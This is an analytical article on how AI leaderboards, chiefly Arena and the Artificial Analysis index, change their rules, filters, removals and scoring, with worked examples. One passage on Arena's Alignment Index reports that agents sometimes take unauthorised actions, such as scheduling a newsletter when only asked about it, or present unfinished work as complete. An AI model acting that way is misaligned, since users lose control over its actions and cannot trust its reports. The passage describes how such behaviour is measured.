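In April 2025, Singh and colleagues published a much broader examination of removals in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of these, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in fewer contests than its commercial rivals. Their other main complaint was that a few companies could test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the best result.

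*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined removals using the leaderboard tables that the operator published between 9 January 2024 and 23 April 2025, which contained 243 models from 42 developers. It counted a model as inactive if the model averaged ten or fewer contests between 3 March and 23 April 2025, and 205 models met that definition. The site's public code listed only 47 models as retired.

The paper says that the operator had "silently deprecated" all 205. Its own percentages suggest a lower number. An appendix gives separate rates for models on the official list and models that had stopped playing without being listed, and these rates fit the following counts:

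| Licence | Models | Inactive and listed as retired | Inactive and not listed | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 120 | 36 | 60 | 24 |
| Open-weight | 82 | 2 | 71 | 9 |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 0 | 36 | 5 |
| All | 243 | 38 | 167 | 38 |

(Open-weight models are free to download, but their licences carry restrictions. The paper's abstract gives their number as 83, so the reconstruction may be off by one.) On these figures, 205 models were inactive, and 167 of them had been removed without notice. Open models make up 107 of the 167, or 64%, which matches the share Singh and colleagues report for silent removals. The remaining 38 inactive models were on the official list of 47, and the other nine on that list were probably not among the 243.

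Singh and colleagues describe open models as "far more likely" to be removed. The table supports this for removals without notice, which affected 87% of open models and 50% of proprietary ones. Total removals differed much less, at 89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones, though proprietary models were still nearly twice as likely to remain active (20% compared with 11%). These figures do not adjust for the models' age or strength. If open models on the site tended to be older or weaker, removing models on those grounds, regardless of licence, would still have removed a larger share of them.

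The paper suggests that models could become nearly inactive without anyone deciding to retire them. The site shows new models more often than established ones, so adding many new or unreleased models leaves fewer contests for the rest. The published sampling weights, which allow a rough estimate of this effect, are 5 for a model with fewer than 3,000 votes, 3 for models in the top ten and 1 for most others. If the site had 20 new models, the top ten and 40 others, each of the 40 would fill about 0.6% of the places in contests. The site collected around 3 million votes in its first two years, or roughly 4,000 a day. Each vote compares two models, so each of the 40 would still appear about 50 times a day. Crowding alone therefore does not seem enough to explain 205 nearly inactive models, and the site had probably stopped including most of them in contests.

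Retirement also cuts off data to a model's developer, because companies that serve their own models to the site receive the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that proprietary developers received 61.4% of all the data, with Google and OpenAI each receiving about a fifth of the total. Open-weight models together received 29.7%, and fully open-source models 8.9%. Unequal retirement can therefore affect future models as well as the ratings of old ones.

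### When the questions change after a model has left

In the vote records that Singh and colleagues examined, the share of visitors' prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese rose to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and then fell back to 6.2%.

A shift of that size can leave a retired model with the wrong rating. Suppose model R beats model S on 60% of English prompts and 30% of prompts in other languages. When 24% of prompts are in other languages, R wins 0.76 × 60% + 0.24 × 30%, or 52.8% of their contests, and its rating is about 20 points above S's. The operator then retires R, and the share of prompts in other languages later rises to 44%. R would now win 46.8% of contests with S, so its rating should be about 22 points below S's. But nobody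 votes on R any more, so the table still shows it 20 points ahead.

A new model, N, then joins the site. It has the same strengths as S, so it wins half of its contests against S and gets the same rating. The table ranks R above both, although both would beat R on the current mix of questions. More votes on N and S would narrow the confidence intervals but would not correct R's place.

When two models are almost evenly matched, one percentage point of win probability is worth about 7 rating points. R's expected win rate changes by 0.20 × 30, or 6 percentage points, so the error in its rating is roughly 7 × 6, or 42 rating points. If the share of other languages had risen by only 5 percentage points, and R's win rates in the two groups had differed by only 10, the error would have been less than 4 rating points. That is smaller than the standard error for a model with 3,000 votes, which is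 about 6 rating points by the paper's formula (347 divided by the square root of the number of votes). If R had been equally good against S in every language, there would have been no error, however much the questions changed.

Keeping R on the site would have solved only part of the problem. With equal numbers of votes before and after the change, R would have won 49.8% of its contests with S overall, and the fit would have rated them almost level. R's rating would have been closer to its current strength but still about 20 points too high, because the fit weights old and new votes equally.

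Singh and colleagues ran a simulation to show that a retirement can also change the order of the models that remain. It has four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. D is weak on Task 1 but very good against B and C on Task 2:

| Opponent | D's chance of winning on Task 1 | D's chance of winning on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% |
| B | 10% | 80% |
| C | 30% | 90% |

The first 1,000 contests are mostly Task 1, and the next 1,000 shift towards Task 2. In one version, all four models (A to D) stay in throughout, and in the other, D is removed after the first 1,000 contests. Removing D lowers A and D in the ranking and raises B and C.

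A simpler calculation shows why. Every pair meets once in each half, and each half uses only one task. With ties counted as half a win, the expected number of wins from six contests is 3.45 for A, 3.35 for B, 2.70 for D and 2.50 for C, and the Bradley–Terry order is A, B, D, C. If D leaves at half-time, the expected number of wins is 3.15 for B, 2.65 for A and 2.40 for C from five contests each, and 0.80 for D from three. The order becomes B, A, C, D. D's departure removes second-half contests that B and C would mostly have lost and that A would probably have won, although D had become strong by then.

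The simulation uses very large reversals. For example, D's chance of beating B goes from 10% to 80%, much more than a change in the language of the questions would normally produce. The ranking without retirement, which Singh and colleagues call the true one, is an average over both halves. On Task 2 alone, the order would be A, D, B, C, which the simulation doesn't produce with or without retirement. The simulation shows that retirement can change the remaining models' ranks, but it doesn't estimate how often this has happened on the site.

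The mix of questions changed again when Arena added votes from converted one-to-one chats, which it had been collecting since March 2026. These votes cover more coding and more long and difficult questions than the older votes did. Models that Arena had retired before March never answered these questions, so the rating of a retired model that was unusually good or bad at coding is now based on a noticeably different mix of questions from the ratings of current models.

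### When too few contests link the models

Singh and colleagues also argue that retiring many models could break the chains of matches that let a Bradley–Terry fit compare models that have never faced each other. The fit requires that, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Otherwise the votes do not determine a finite gap between the groups, and any gap a program reports comes from the program's settings.

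Their simulation of this problem has seven models with known strengths, from 1450 down to 1000. It runs 2,000 contests in which every model can meet every other, and another 2,000 in which each model can meet only some of the others. The fit recovers the correct order from the first set, but it puts the four weakest models, D, E, F and G, in the wrong order from the second.

This is a weaker argument against retirement than the one about changing questions. Retiring a model stops new votes on it, but the old votes stay in the record, so models that were already connected remain connected. New models then join by being compared with those that remain active. To split the table in two, the operator would have to delete votes or replace all the active models at once. Singh and colleagues say that Arena's real record could become disconnected, but they do not report that it had.

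Long chains of comparisons make ratings less certain. If 3,000 votes directly compare two equally strong models, the gap between their ratings has a standard error of about 6 points. If the only link is a chain of four such sets of votes, the standard error is about 13 points, because it grows with the square root of the number of links. In practice, there are usually many chains between two models, so the uncertainty is smaller. This kind of error raises ratings as often as it lowers them, shrinks with more votes, and is included in the published confidence intervals.

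A chain of comparisons can also carry a bias when the questions change. If model S is the only one that has been compared with both an older generation and a newer one, and it performs 20 points worse on the new questions, every new model compared with S will look 20 points too strong relative to the old generation. The new models will still be in the correct order among themselves. But a reader comparing a 2025 model with a retired one from 2023 would be misled, and the confidence intervals would not reflect this error. Having many long-lived models from different developers helps, because their gains and losses on new questions are likely to partly cancel out.

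### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* contained three promises and a longer list of objections. LMArena promised to mark retired models and explain more clearly how it chose which models to retire. It also promised to state in its policy that every developer may test several unreleased variants. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes.

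LMArena objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the data. It said its own statistics showed 40.9%, and that the paper's figure was lower because it left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The difference is mostly a matter of definition, since the paper's separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's total.

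LMArena also raised several objections about private testing. It argued that its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It put the advantage from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrank as new votes came in. It said the much larger gain in the paper came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen.

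Singh and colleagues had also submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that this was ordinary noise, since the confidence intervals overlapped. Readers may therefore be unable to tell which of two models in that part of the table is better, even when four others rank between them.

LMArena also said that the 112% relative gain on ArenaHard from training on Arena data did not represent results on the live site, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. It said that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience.

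LMArena did not dispute the number of inactive models or either simulation about removal. Its promise to mark retired models suggests it accepted at least the complaint about insufficient notice. In the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, Singh and colleagues still claimed that proprietary models had fewer removals. Their slides repeated the warnings about changing questions and disconnected comparisons.

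### The written rule for retirement

Under its May 2025 policy, LMArena may retire a model that has collected 3,000 votes if two newer models have joined its series and/or more than three providers offer models with a higher overall Arena score at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues had criticised the same rule in an earlier version of the policy as impossible to check, because it does not define a series, prices change and differ between hosting companies, and many of the models are free on Arena itself. The new policy did not change the rule's wording.

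The "and/or" could mean that LMArena can retire a model when it meets either condition or only when it meets both. If either is enough, LMArena can retire a model that has two successors even when nothing better is available at its price. An outsider who sees a model disappear cannot tell which reading LMArena applied.

The rule also counts any lead, however small, as "strictly better". A model rated one point below four cheaper rivals qualifies for retirement, even though the standard error of its rating is about 6 points at 3,000 votes. Some models will qualify because of an unlucky run of votes, and their ratings can't recover after they are retired. Their final ratings will therefore tend to be too low, though probably by only a few points. A large change in the questions can cause a much larger error, but this bias would occur even if the questions never changed.

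Singh and colleagues proposed retiring the lowest 30% of models in each licence group once their ratings had settled. This would treat open and proprietary models more equally and make that treatment easier to check, but a retired model's rating could still go out of date. LMSYS addressed that problem more directly when it brought back the March version of GPT-4 for new votes, although this only works while someone can still run the model.

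LMArena became more open about its decisions. It promised in its policy to publish a list of retired models from 15 June 2025 and, from 1 July, all the votes and model names behind the public leaderboard. Anyone can use those votes to recalculate the ratings without the contests involving retired models and see which ratings change. It is harder to test whether changes in the prompts caused those differences, because LMArena committed to releasing the votes but said only that it might share some of the prompts. Arena's changelog now directs readers to GitHub for removals, though it also lists a few itself. For example, it records that in June 2026 Arena removed a preview version of Qwen3.7 Plus from its vision table on the day it added the finished model.

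### How few votes can decide first place

Deleting a model's votes can change the ranking in ways that retiring the model does not, and very few deletions may be enough to change the order near the top. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They could not try every combination, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. The refit confirmed every change they report, but the method may miss smaller sets.

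They used vote records that the site had released, not the live table. They also ran the test on basketball results:

| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
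| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 Turbo (GPT-4-1106-preview) from second place to first, ahead of a later version of the same model. In both votes, the earlier version had unexpectedly lost to a much lower-ranked model, once to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th.

Upsets like these have an unusually large effect because they were so unlikely under the fitted ratings. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing a loss that had a 5% chance of happening might raise its rating by about a sixth of a point, roughly twice as much as removing a loss to an equal opponent. Removing two upsets would therefore raise it by perhaps a third of a point, so the two versions of GPT-4 Turbo must have had almost identical ratings beforehand.

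Huang and colleagues also removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, and the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. A leader would lose first place in about 23 of 100 trials if its lead were less than a tenth of the lead's standard error. In all the other datasets, the leader kept first place in every trial. The finding about two votes is best understood as evidence that first place was a tie. It does not mean that two votes could overturn a lead of 20 or 30 points.

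Arena partly allows for this by giving models the same rank when their confidence intervals overlap. Under that rule, Huang and colleagues still needed to remove only 29 votes, or 0.05% of the total, to change which models shared first place. A model close to the boundary between two ranks can cross it after a small change.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's rankings were harder to change because it used expert judges and carefully written questions. But it also compared only six models, and its leader may have been further ahead. The researchers found that the size of the gap between two models affects how easily they change places. The basketball result supports this, since voters don't decide the outcome of a game.

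The two decisive votes involved old, low-ranked models of the kind an operator is likely to remove. If Arena had retired Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B but kept the votes on them, the two upsets would still have counted. If it had deleted those votes, it would have removed the upsets along with many wins by both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, and only a new fit could show which version would then come first.

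## 2024 to 2026: Arena changes its default view and filters

Arena can also change its ranking without removing models. Since August 2024, its operators have added terms to the rating formula and changed which ranking visitors see first and which votes count. The first change was style control, a second rating computed from the same votes and meant to remove the effect of an answer's length and formatting.

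### How style control works

The method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post about two rankings that had puzzled users. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people expected from using them. LMSYS suspected that voters favored long answers with many headings and lists.

To test this, LMSYS measured four features of both answers in every contest: the length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature it took the difference between the two answers and divided it by their sum:

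(feature of A − feature of B)/(feature of A + feature of B)

The division makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens becomes 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. (AlpacaEval, an automatic test that also corrects for length, starts from the plain difference and would treat the two gaps alike.) LMSYS then normalised the results so it could compare the effects of the four features.

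The last step adds these differences to the Bradley–Terry formula. In rating points, the estimated probability that a voter prefers A's answer becomes

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + S)/400))

where S is the advantage that A gets from style. The fit estimates the ratings and the size of each style effect together, from the same votes. With LMSYS's estimates,

S = 43 × length + 5 × lists + 4 × headers + 3 × bold

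where each word stands for the normalised difference in that feature. (LMSYS reports the four numbers as 0.249, 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, and multiplying by 173.7 converts them to rating points.) If two models have equal ratings and A's answer is longer by one unit, voters choose A about 56% of the time. The plain fit would credit A with that advantage. The style-controlled fit attributes it to length.

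The fit can separate a model's strength from the effect of answer length because each model's answers vary in length. If A usually writes more than B, the informative contests are those in which A wrote less. If A still wins most of them, its rating stays high. If A wins only when its answer is longer, the fit attributes those wins to length.

LMSYS acknowledged a weakness in this reasoning. Some answers are long because the model worked through a hard problem step by step, which may also make them better. In those cases, the length term removes part of a real advantage. LMSYS could not tell how often this happened because it had not assigned answer lengths at random, and it said it hoped to run randomised trials. Until someone does, a style-controlled rating is best read as an estimate of how people would vote if both answers had the same length and formatting, which is not quite a rating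 of substance.

### Which models rose and fell

LMSYS published the ranks with and without the new terms. It also published results that controlled for length alone and for formatting alone.

| Model | Plain rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
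| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o stayed first, and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed second. xAI's Grok-2, which had shared second place with them, fell to fifth. The smaller Grok-2 mini fell the most, by 12 places. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th.

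LMSYS also wrote that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had risen substantially, but it ranked sixth in the overall table both times. Arena allowed ties, and five models had shared sixth place. Three of them fell and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, so Llama's position improved relative to its neighbours.

Claude 3 Opus ranks 14th, eighth or tenth depending on which features the fit controls for. When LMSYS left length out, the estimated effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because long answers also contain more lists and the list term absorbed some of the effect of length. In that case, the adjustment would have raised the scores of models that use little formatting too much. LMSYS accepted that deciding what counts as style is partly a matter of interpretation.

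In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added the number of emojis and the answer's emotional tone, on a scale from very negative to very positive, to the list of features. They planned to offer this version in every category. Arena's changelog, which starts in July 2025, has no entry on whether the default rating includes these features.

### When style control became the default

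Style control began as an option and became the default on the text leaderboard by the end of 2025. The switch probably came between late May and mid-July of that year. When LMArena relaunched its site in May, it mentioned style control as a feature but did not call it the default. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company has logged all changes to its methods since July 2025. The log starts on 14 July and has no entry for the switch, which suggests that the switch came earlier. This is uncertain because the log has other gaps.

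Because the entry is missing, the log also doesn't record why Arena made the switch. The 2024 argument would support it, since most visitors never change a setting and developers compete for the number that people quote. If the plain rating were the default, a developer could move up the leaderboard by making its model wordier, which should help much less with style control on.

Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy of the text table from 25 June, shows how style control affected ranks at about that time. Google's models were first and second with or without it. Two OpenAI models, one from DeepSeek and one from xAI tied for third without style control. With it, one OpenAI model tied for second and the other was third, while DeepSeek's fell to sixth and xAI's to seventh.

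Arena did the opposite with the Search leaderboard, which it added to the new site on 6 August 2025 and returned to the plain rating on 26 August. Style control was therefore the default there for at most 20 days. Arena said the plain rating would stay while it studied how style affects votes on search answers, and it has not logged a return to style control. A reader who sees a model score higher on Text than on Search should therefore check the setting on each leaderboard before drawing conclusions about the model's ability to search.

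### Bets that named the setting

Prediction markets had to specify the setting because they paid out on a single number from the table. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* describes a contract on the company whose model had the highest Arena score at noon Eastern time on 30 September 2025, "with the style control on". Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* describes a contract for the last day of the year, which specified the text leaderboard "set to default (style control on)". Both contracts also put "(Style Control On)" in the title. If two models had the same score, the company whose name came first alphabetically won, so Google would have beaten xAI.

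The September wording is safer because the later contract would have pointed to two different tables if Arena had changed its default in December. Neither wording protected bettors against changes in how Arena calculated scores. On 17 September, 13 days before the first contract settled, Arena began excluding votes from people with unusual voting patterns, and the contract used whatever score the table then showed.

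### Ranks without ties

*LMArena's Ranking Method* (LMArena, 2025), published on 14 November 2025, also changed the meaning of a rank. Until then, a model's rank was one more than the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could share a rank. Now each model gets its own raw rank, based only on its score, and a rank spread. Arena calculates the best rank in the spread the same way it calculated the old rank. The worst rank is one more than the number of other models whose intervals reach above the lower end of that model's interval.

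Suppose four models have these scores, each with an interval of 6 points either side:

| Model | Score | Old rank | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1 | 1 | 1–3 |
| B | 1494 | 1 | 2 | 1–3 |
| C | 1490 | 1 | 3 | 1–4 |
| D | 1480 | 3 | 4 | 3–4 |

Model C was joint first under the old rule and is third under the new one, though its score and interval are the same. The new display gives more information because it shows that C might be anywhere from first to fourth. But anyone comparing ranks from before and after November 2025 has to compare the old rank with the best rank in the new spread. Comparing it with the new raw rank will make many models appear to have dropped.

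### Filters that reach back into old votes

Arena recalculates its ratings from stored votes, so a new filter can change results based on old votes. Its first logged changes, in July 2025, strengthened two existing filters. One limits the number of votes kept on the most repeated prompts and removes about 10% of all votes. The other removes conversations in which the visitor tried to find out a model's name, which account for less than 4%.

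Later that month Arena also reweighted the remaining votes, giving less weight to votes on common match-ups and more to votes on rare ones, to compensate for the large number of contests that some models play. This makes the scores depend less on which contests the operator chooses, but it also makes them less precise. If one match-up has 900 votes and another has 100, and both get the same total weight, the 1,000 votes are about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones. Arena reported wider confidence intervals and expected more ties.

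The filter of 17 September 2025 removes votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. Random votes pull every win rate towards one half. If a model wins 70% of sincere votes against another and 5% of all votes are coin tosses, its measured win rate is 69%, and the estimated gap shrinks from 147 points to 139. Removing the random votes restores the larger gap. The new gap is more accurate, but it is not comparable with one recorded in August, because part of the difference comes from the filter. Arena did not publish the number of votes it removed or its definition of an unusual pattern, so outsiders cannot estimate the size of that part.

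Other filters remove prompts from tables where they don't belong. After Google released its image generator nano-banana, visitors began asking for pictures in contests between models that could only write. Arena removed these requests from the vision ratings on 2 September 2025 and from the text ratings six days later. In October it adopted a stricter definition of a coding prompt, which made the Coding category smaller and a better measure of programming. Suppose 10% of the old category was not really about code, and model X beat model Y on 60% of the real coding prompts but only 45% of the rest. X's lead would have been 60 rating points before the change and 70 after it. A reader comparing the two tables might wrongly conclude that X had become better at programming.

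Redefining a category can also look like a change in what people ask. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* shows that the share of prompts classified as testing instruction following fell after April 2025. LMArena explained that it had introduced a stricter classifier, so at least part of the decline came from the change in labelling.

In January 2026, Arena rebuilt the pipeline that processes its votes. The new version applies the existing filters more consistently and removes duplicate votes in the image and video tables. Arena said rankings changed very little, though it warned of larger changes for models and tables with few votes. A comparison across this date is probably safe for a leading text model but may not be for a new video model.

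Arena then changed who could vote on its video leaderboards. The video contests started on the chat service Discord, where people could vote on videos that someone else had requested, and Arena kept a separate category for votes by the person who wrote the prompt. After the contests moved to Arena's own site, only that person could vote, so Arena merged all the votes into one category in March 2026. The overall ratings reflect onlookers' preferences less and less as votes from prompt authors accumulate.

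### A new source of votes

In May 2026, Arena added votes from converted one-to-one chats, drawing them from 10% of those chats. The additional votes narrow the confidence intervals, and the new prompts better reflect how people use a chatbot in the middle of a task.

Arena corrected these votes for position and company in the same way as it controls for style, by adding one term to the fit for each. The company correction has a weakness similar to that of the length term. If people choose a company's model for the kind of task it does best, another model from that company may win because it is better at the task, and the correction would remove some of this advantage.

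Arena also discards a converted contest if the visitor skips the vote, so these contests produce no ties. That can widen the gaps between models. If 50 of 100 visitors prefer A, 30 prefer B and 20 have no preference, counting each tie as half a win gives A 60% of the wins and a 70-point lead. If the 20 undecided visitors skip instead, A wins 62.5% of the remaining votes and leads by 89 points. The effect on the actual table must be much smaller, because the new votes were added to a large number of old ones. But the mix of prompts and the treatment of undecided visitors changed together, and neither of the new terms corrects for these changes.

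### Scores revised for one model

On 12 July 2026, Arena restricted Claude Fable 5 to votes from that month in its Code, Vision, Document and Search tables. The model had entered the first three on 10 June and Search on 15 June, so the change removed all its June votes from these tables and left at most 12 days of votes. The entry does not include the Text table, which the model had also joined on 10 June, so its June votes presumably still count there.

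Arena gave no reason in the log for dropping the votes. It may have dropped them because the model, or the way Anthropic served it, changed around the beginning of July. If so, the new scores reflect the current version more accurately, and a Fable 5 score copied in June belongs to a different product. If neither changed, dropping the votes would be much harder to justify. LMSYS was more transparent in a similar situation in 2023, when it listed the March and June versions of GPT-4 as separate models, so the old version kept its score and readers could see both.

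Reusing a model's name can cause the same confusion. In March 2026, Arena added a date to the name of an older version of xAI's image generator and gave the undated name, grok-imagine-image, to the latest version. Someone who looked up that name in February and again in April would have found the scores of two different models.

### Redefined agent scores

In June, Arena (2026) launched a leaderboard for agents that scores sessions on five signals instead of head-to-head votes. Visitors give an agent a job, such as writing a program or researching a market, and Arena assigns the underlying model at random. The signals are whether the user marked the task as a success, whether the user praised the result more than they complained, whether the agent acted on corrections, how fast it recovered from a failed command, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. The overall score is the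 average of the five.

Arena reported each result as a net improvement over a baseline, usually the average of all the models in the table. On 13 August, Arena (2026) showed Claude Opus 5 with an improvement of 12.19% in a table of 49 models. This score depends on which models are in the table. If three models succeed on 60%, 50% and 40% of tasks, their average is 50% and their scores are +10, 0 and −10. If a fourth model with 70% is added, the average rises to 55% and the first three drop to +5, −5 and −15, even though their performance hasn't changed. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so a model's score can change as older sessions lose weight.

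On 30 September 2026 Arena redefined Steerability, the signal for acting on corrections. The old version looked only at what happened after a user had corrected the agent. Suppose model X needs 2 corrections in 100 turns and fixes one of the mistakes, while model Y needs 20 corrections and fixes 15. The old method gives X 50% and Y 75%, although X is plainly less trouble to work with. The new method evaluates every turn that Arena can judge. If it simply counted the turns that needed no correction, X would have 98% and Y 80%. (Arena's actual formula also penalises repeated corrections more heavily than single ones.)

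The failed-command signal had much the same flaw. Arena corrected it on 12 October by measuring the rate of failure instead of the speed of recovery, and renamed the signal Bash Reliability. The old version also counted the next successful command as a recovery even if that command was unrelated to the error. The two redefined signals made up two fifths of the overall score at launch, so differences between overall scores from August and late October reflect both real progress and the new definitions.

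Arena explained the Steerability change partly by pointing out that the newest leading models need fewer corrections and had received no credit for it. Arena therefore knew which models stood to gain when it made the change, so the adjustment was post hoc. The case for it is still good, because the flaw in the old method is clear without looking at the results. A model that made no mistakes would have had nothing to be scored on. Arena also applied the new method to every model. However, the new signal is less useful to readers who only want to know how well an agent responds when told it is wrong. The August version measured that directly, while the new one combines it with how often the agent goes wrong in the first place.

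The next revisions came within weeks. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which copies Arena's log, includes a change of 17 November to the Alignment Index, a measure of how often agents take unauthorised actions, present unfinished work as complete, or attribute to users choices they never made. Arena had introduced it on 8 October. It now has language models from several companies read each sampled session in full, and it counts a failure when a majority of them agree. If there were three judges, each wrongly flagging 10% of good sessions independently of the others, a majority would wrongly flag only 2.8%. (Judges that make the same mistakes would bring less improvement.)

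Arena also tightened its definitions. If a user asks whether a newsletter is scheduled and the agent responds by scheduling it, that now counts as an unauthorised action. The wider search and stricter definitions raised most models' failure rates but left the rankings broadly the same. A reader who compared a rate from October with one from late November would probably conclude that agents had become less trustworthy. Rankings are therefore safer to compare across this revision than failure rates.

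A day later, according to Releasebot, Arena anchored the agent scores to a set of established models, so a score no longer falls just because the table's average has risen. In the example above, a baseline fixed on the first three models would have left their scores at +10, 0 and −10. Arena also retired the signal for nonexistent tools, since leading models now rarely make that mistake, and added a switch that shows the raw scores. These changes make later comparisons more reliable, but they don't by themselves put the summer's scores on the new scale.

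### What the changelog leaves out

Filtering old votes improves the current table. To compare a current score with one from last year, a reader needs something more, namely last year's table recalculated under the new rule. Arena's entries differ in what they offer:

| Change | Date | What Arena announced about past data or scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual voters | 17 September 2025 | Nothing |
| Coding category | 16 October 2025 | New rule applied to past votes |
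| New pipeline | 13 January 2026 | Filters applied more consistently across all votes |
| Converted chats | 12 May 2026 | Votes from March to May added over the next month |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 July 2026 | One model's scores recalculated in four tables |
| Steerability | 30 September 2026 | Recalculated scores promised "soon" |
| Bash Reliability | 12 October 2026 | Recalculated scores promised "soon" |
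| Alignment Index | 17 November 2026 | Nothing beyond a statement that rankings were similar |

Arena promised recalculated scores only for the two agent signals, and said it would put these scores in its public datasets. It gave no date, and its announcements about agent scores on 17 and 18 November did not mention the recalculation. The public datasets have sometimes lagged behind the site. In andreferretti's thread *Text style control is out of sync*, a user pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the site's top ten but missing from the data. An Arena account replied that it had updated the file by hand and would look into the automatic process.

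The log seems dependable for the changes it covers. The entries in Arena's copy from December 2025 match those in the October 2026 version, apart from small edits such as changes to table names, so Arena does not appear to have rewritten its account of earlier changes. However, the entries rarely give numbers. LMSYS published the ranks before and after when it introduced style control, but the log gives no such comparison for any of the changes in the table above.

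Several changes are missing. One is the new ranking method of November 2025, even though it changed the most quoted column in the table. Others appear only in Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), a separate page about site features. These include seven new web-development categories in May 2026; two new rankings in July, one that accounts for factual accuracy and one that uses models trained on past votes instead of new votes; and new agent categories in August. Arena refers readers to GitHub for model removals, so someone reconstructing the table for a given date needs at least three records.

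Changes to the entry rules are even harder to follow because they appear only as edits to a policy page. In 2025, LMArena's policy was to test a public model until it had 3,000 votes, or fewer if its confidence interval already separated it from its neighbours. By 30 April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the minimum was 1,000 votes, though Arena said it typically collected more. With fewer votes, a model's first published score may now be considerably less certain. A later version of the policy restricts the table to models that are offered by their own developers and available worldwide. It also drops a sentence that allowed a developer to choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a visitor's question. That edit could affect how a model answers every question, but the changelog has no entry for it.

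Outsiders can check some of this. LMArena's published code includes a worked example of the style-controlled ranking, so anyone with the votes can run the fit with or without a given term or filter. But Arena now describes what it releases as "a fraction of the data", which is enough to test how a rule affects rankings in a sample of votes, but not to reproduce the live table before and after a change.

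## January 2024 to August 2026: the Artificial Analysis index from version 1 to 4.1.1

Artificial Analysis numbers the versions of its Intelligence Index, whereas Arena only dates its changes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* ends with a list of versions going back to January 2024. Scores from different versions usually aren't comparable. Scores from the same version should be, but the list shows that Artificial Analysis has sometimes changed graders or ratings without changing the version number.

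### How results become index points

For most components, a model's score is the share of tasks it gets right on the first attempt, averaged over one or more runs. A head-to-head rating, such as the one for AA-Briefcase, has no natural maximum, so Artificial Analysis first rescales it and limits ("clamps") the result to the range from 0 to 1:

clamp((Elo − 500)/2000)

In version 4.1, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company used the same formula for an earlier test of office work, which then had a 20% weight. GDPval-AA v2 takes tasks in 44 occupations from an OpenAI dataset, asks models to produce the documents or spreadsheets, and has language models judge which of two results is better. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 on 16 June, Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1818 on this test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1531. Fable 5's contribution to the index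 was therefore

20 × (1818 − 500)/2000 = 13.2 points

This test contributed 10.3 points to GPT-5.5's index score and 2.9 points more to Fable 5's, which accounts for 2.9 points of Fable 5's five-point lead. At a 20% weight, every 100 rating points on the test add one point to the index.

The clamp removes differences between weak models. On the test's original scale, systems-analysis.ru lists a late-2024 version of GPT-4o at 348, and Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 435 in early June. The formula would give both zero, although an 87-point gap means the judges would prefer Maverick's work about 62% of the time.

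### What freezing protects and what it leaves out

A model's head-to-head rating can change when other models are added. systems-analysis.ru reports that Fable 5's live rating had dropped from 1818 to about 1756 by July. If the index had followed the live rating, Fable 5 would have lost 0.6 index points in a few weeks without being retested. Artificial Analysis prevents this by freezing a model's rating when it adds the model to the index.

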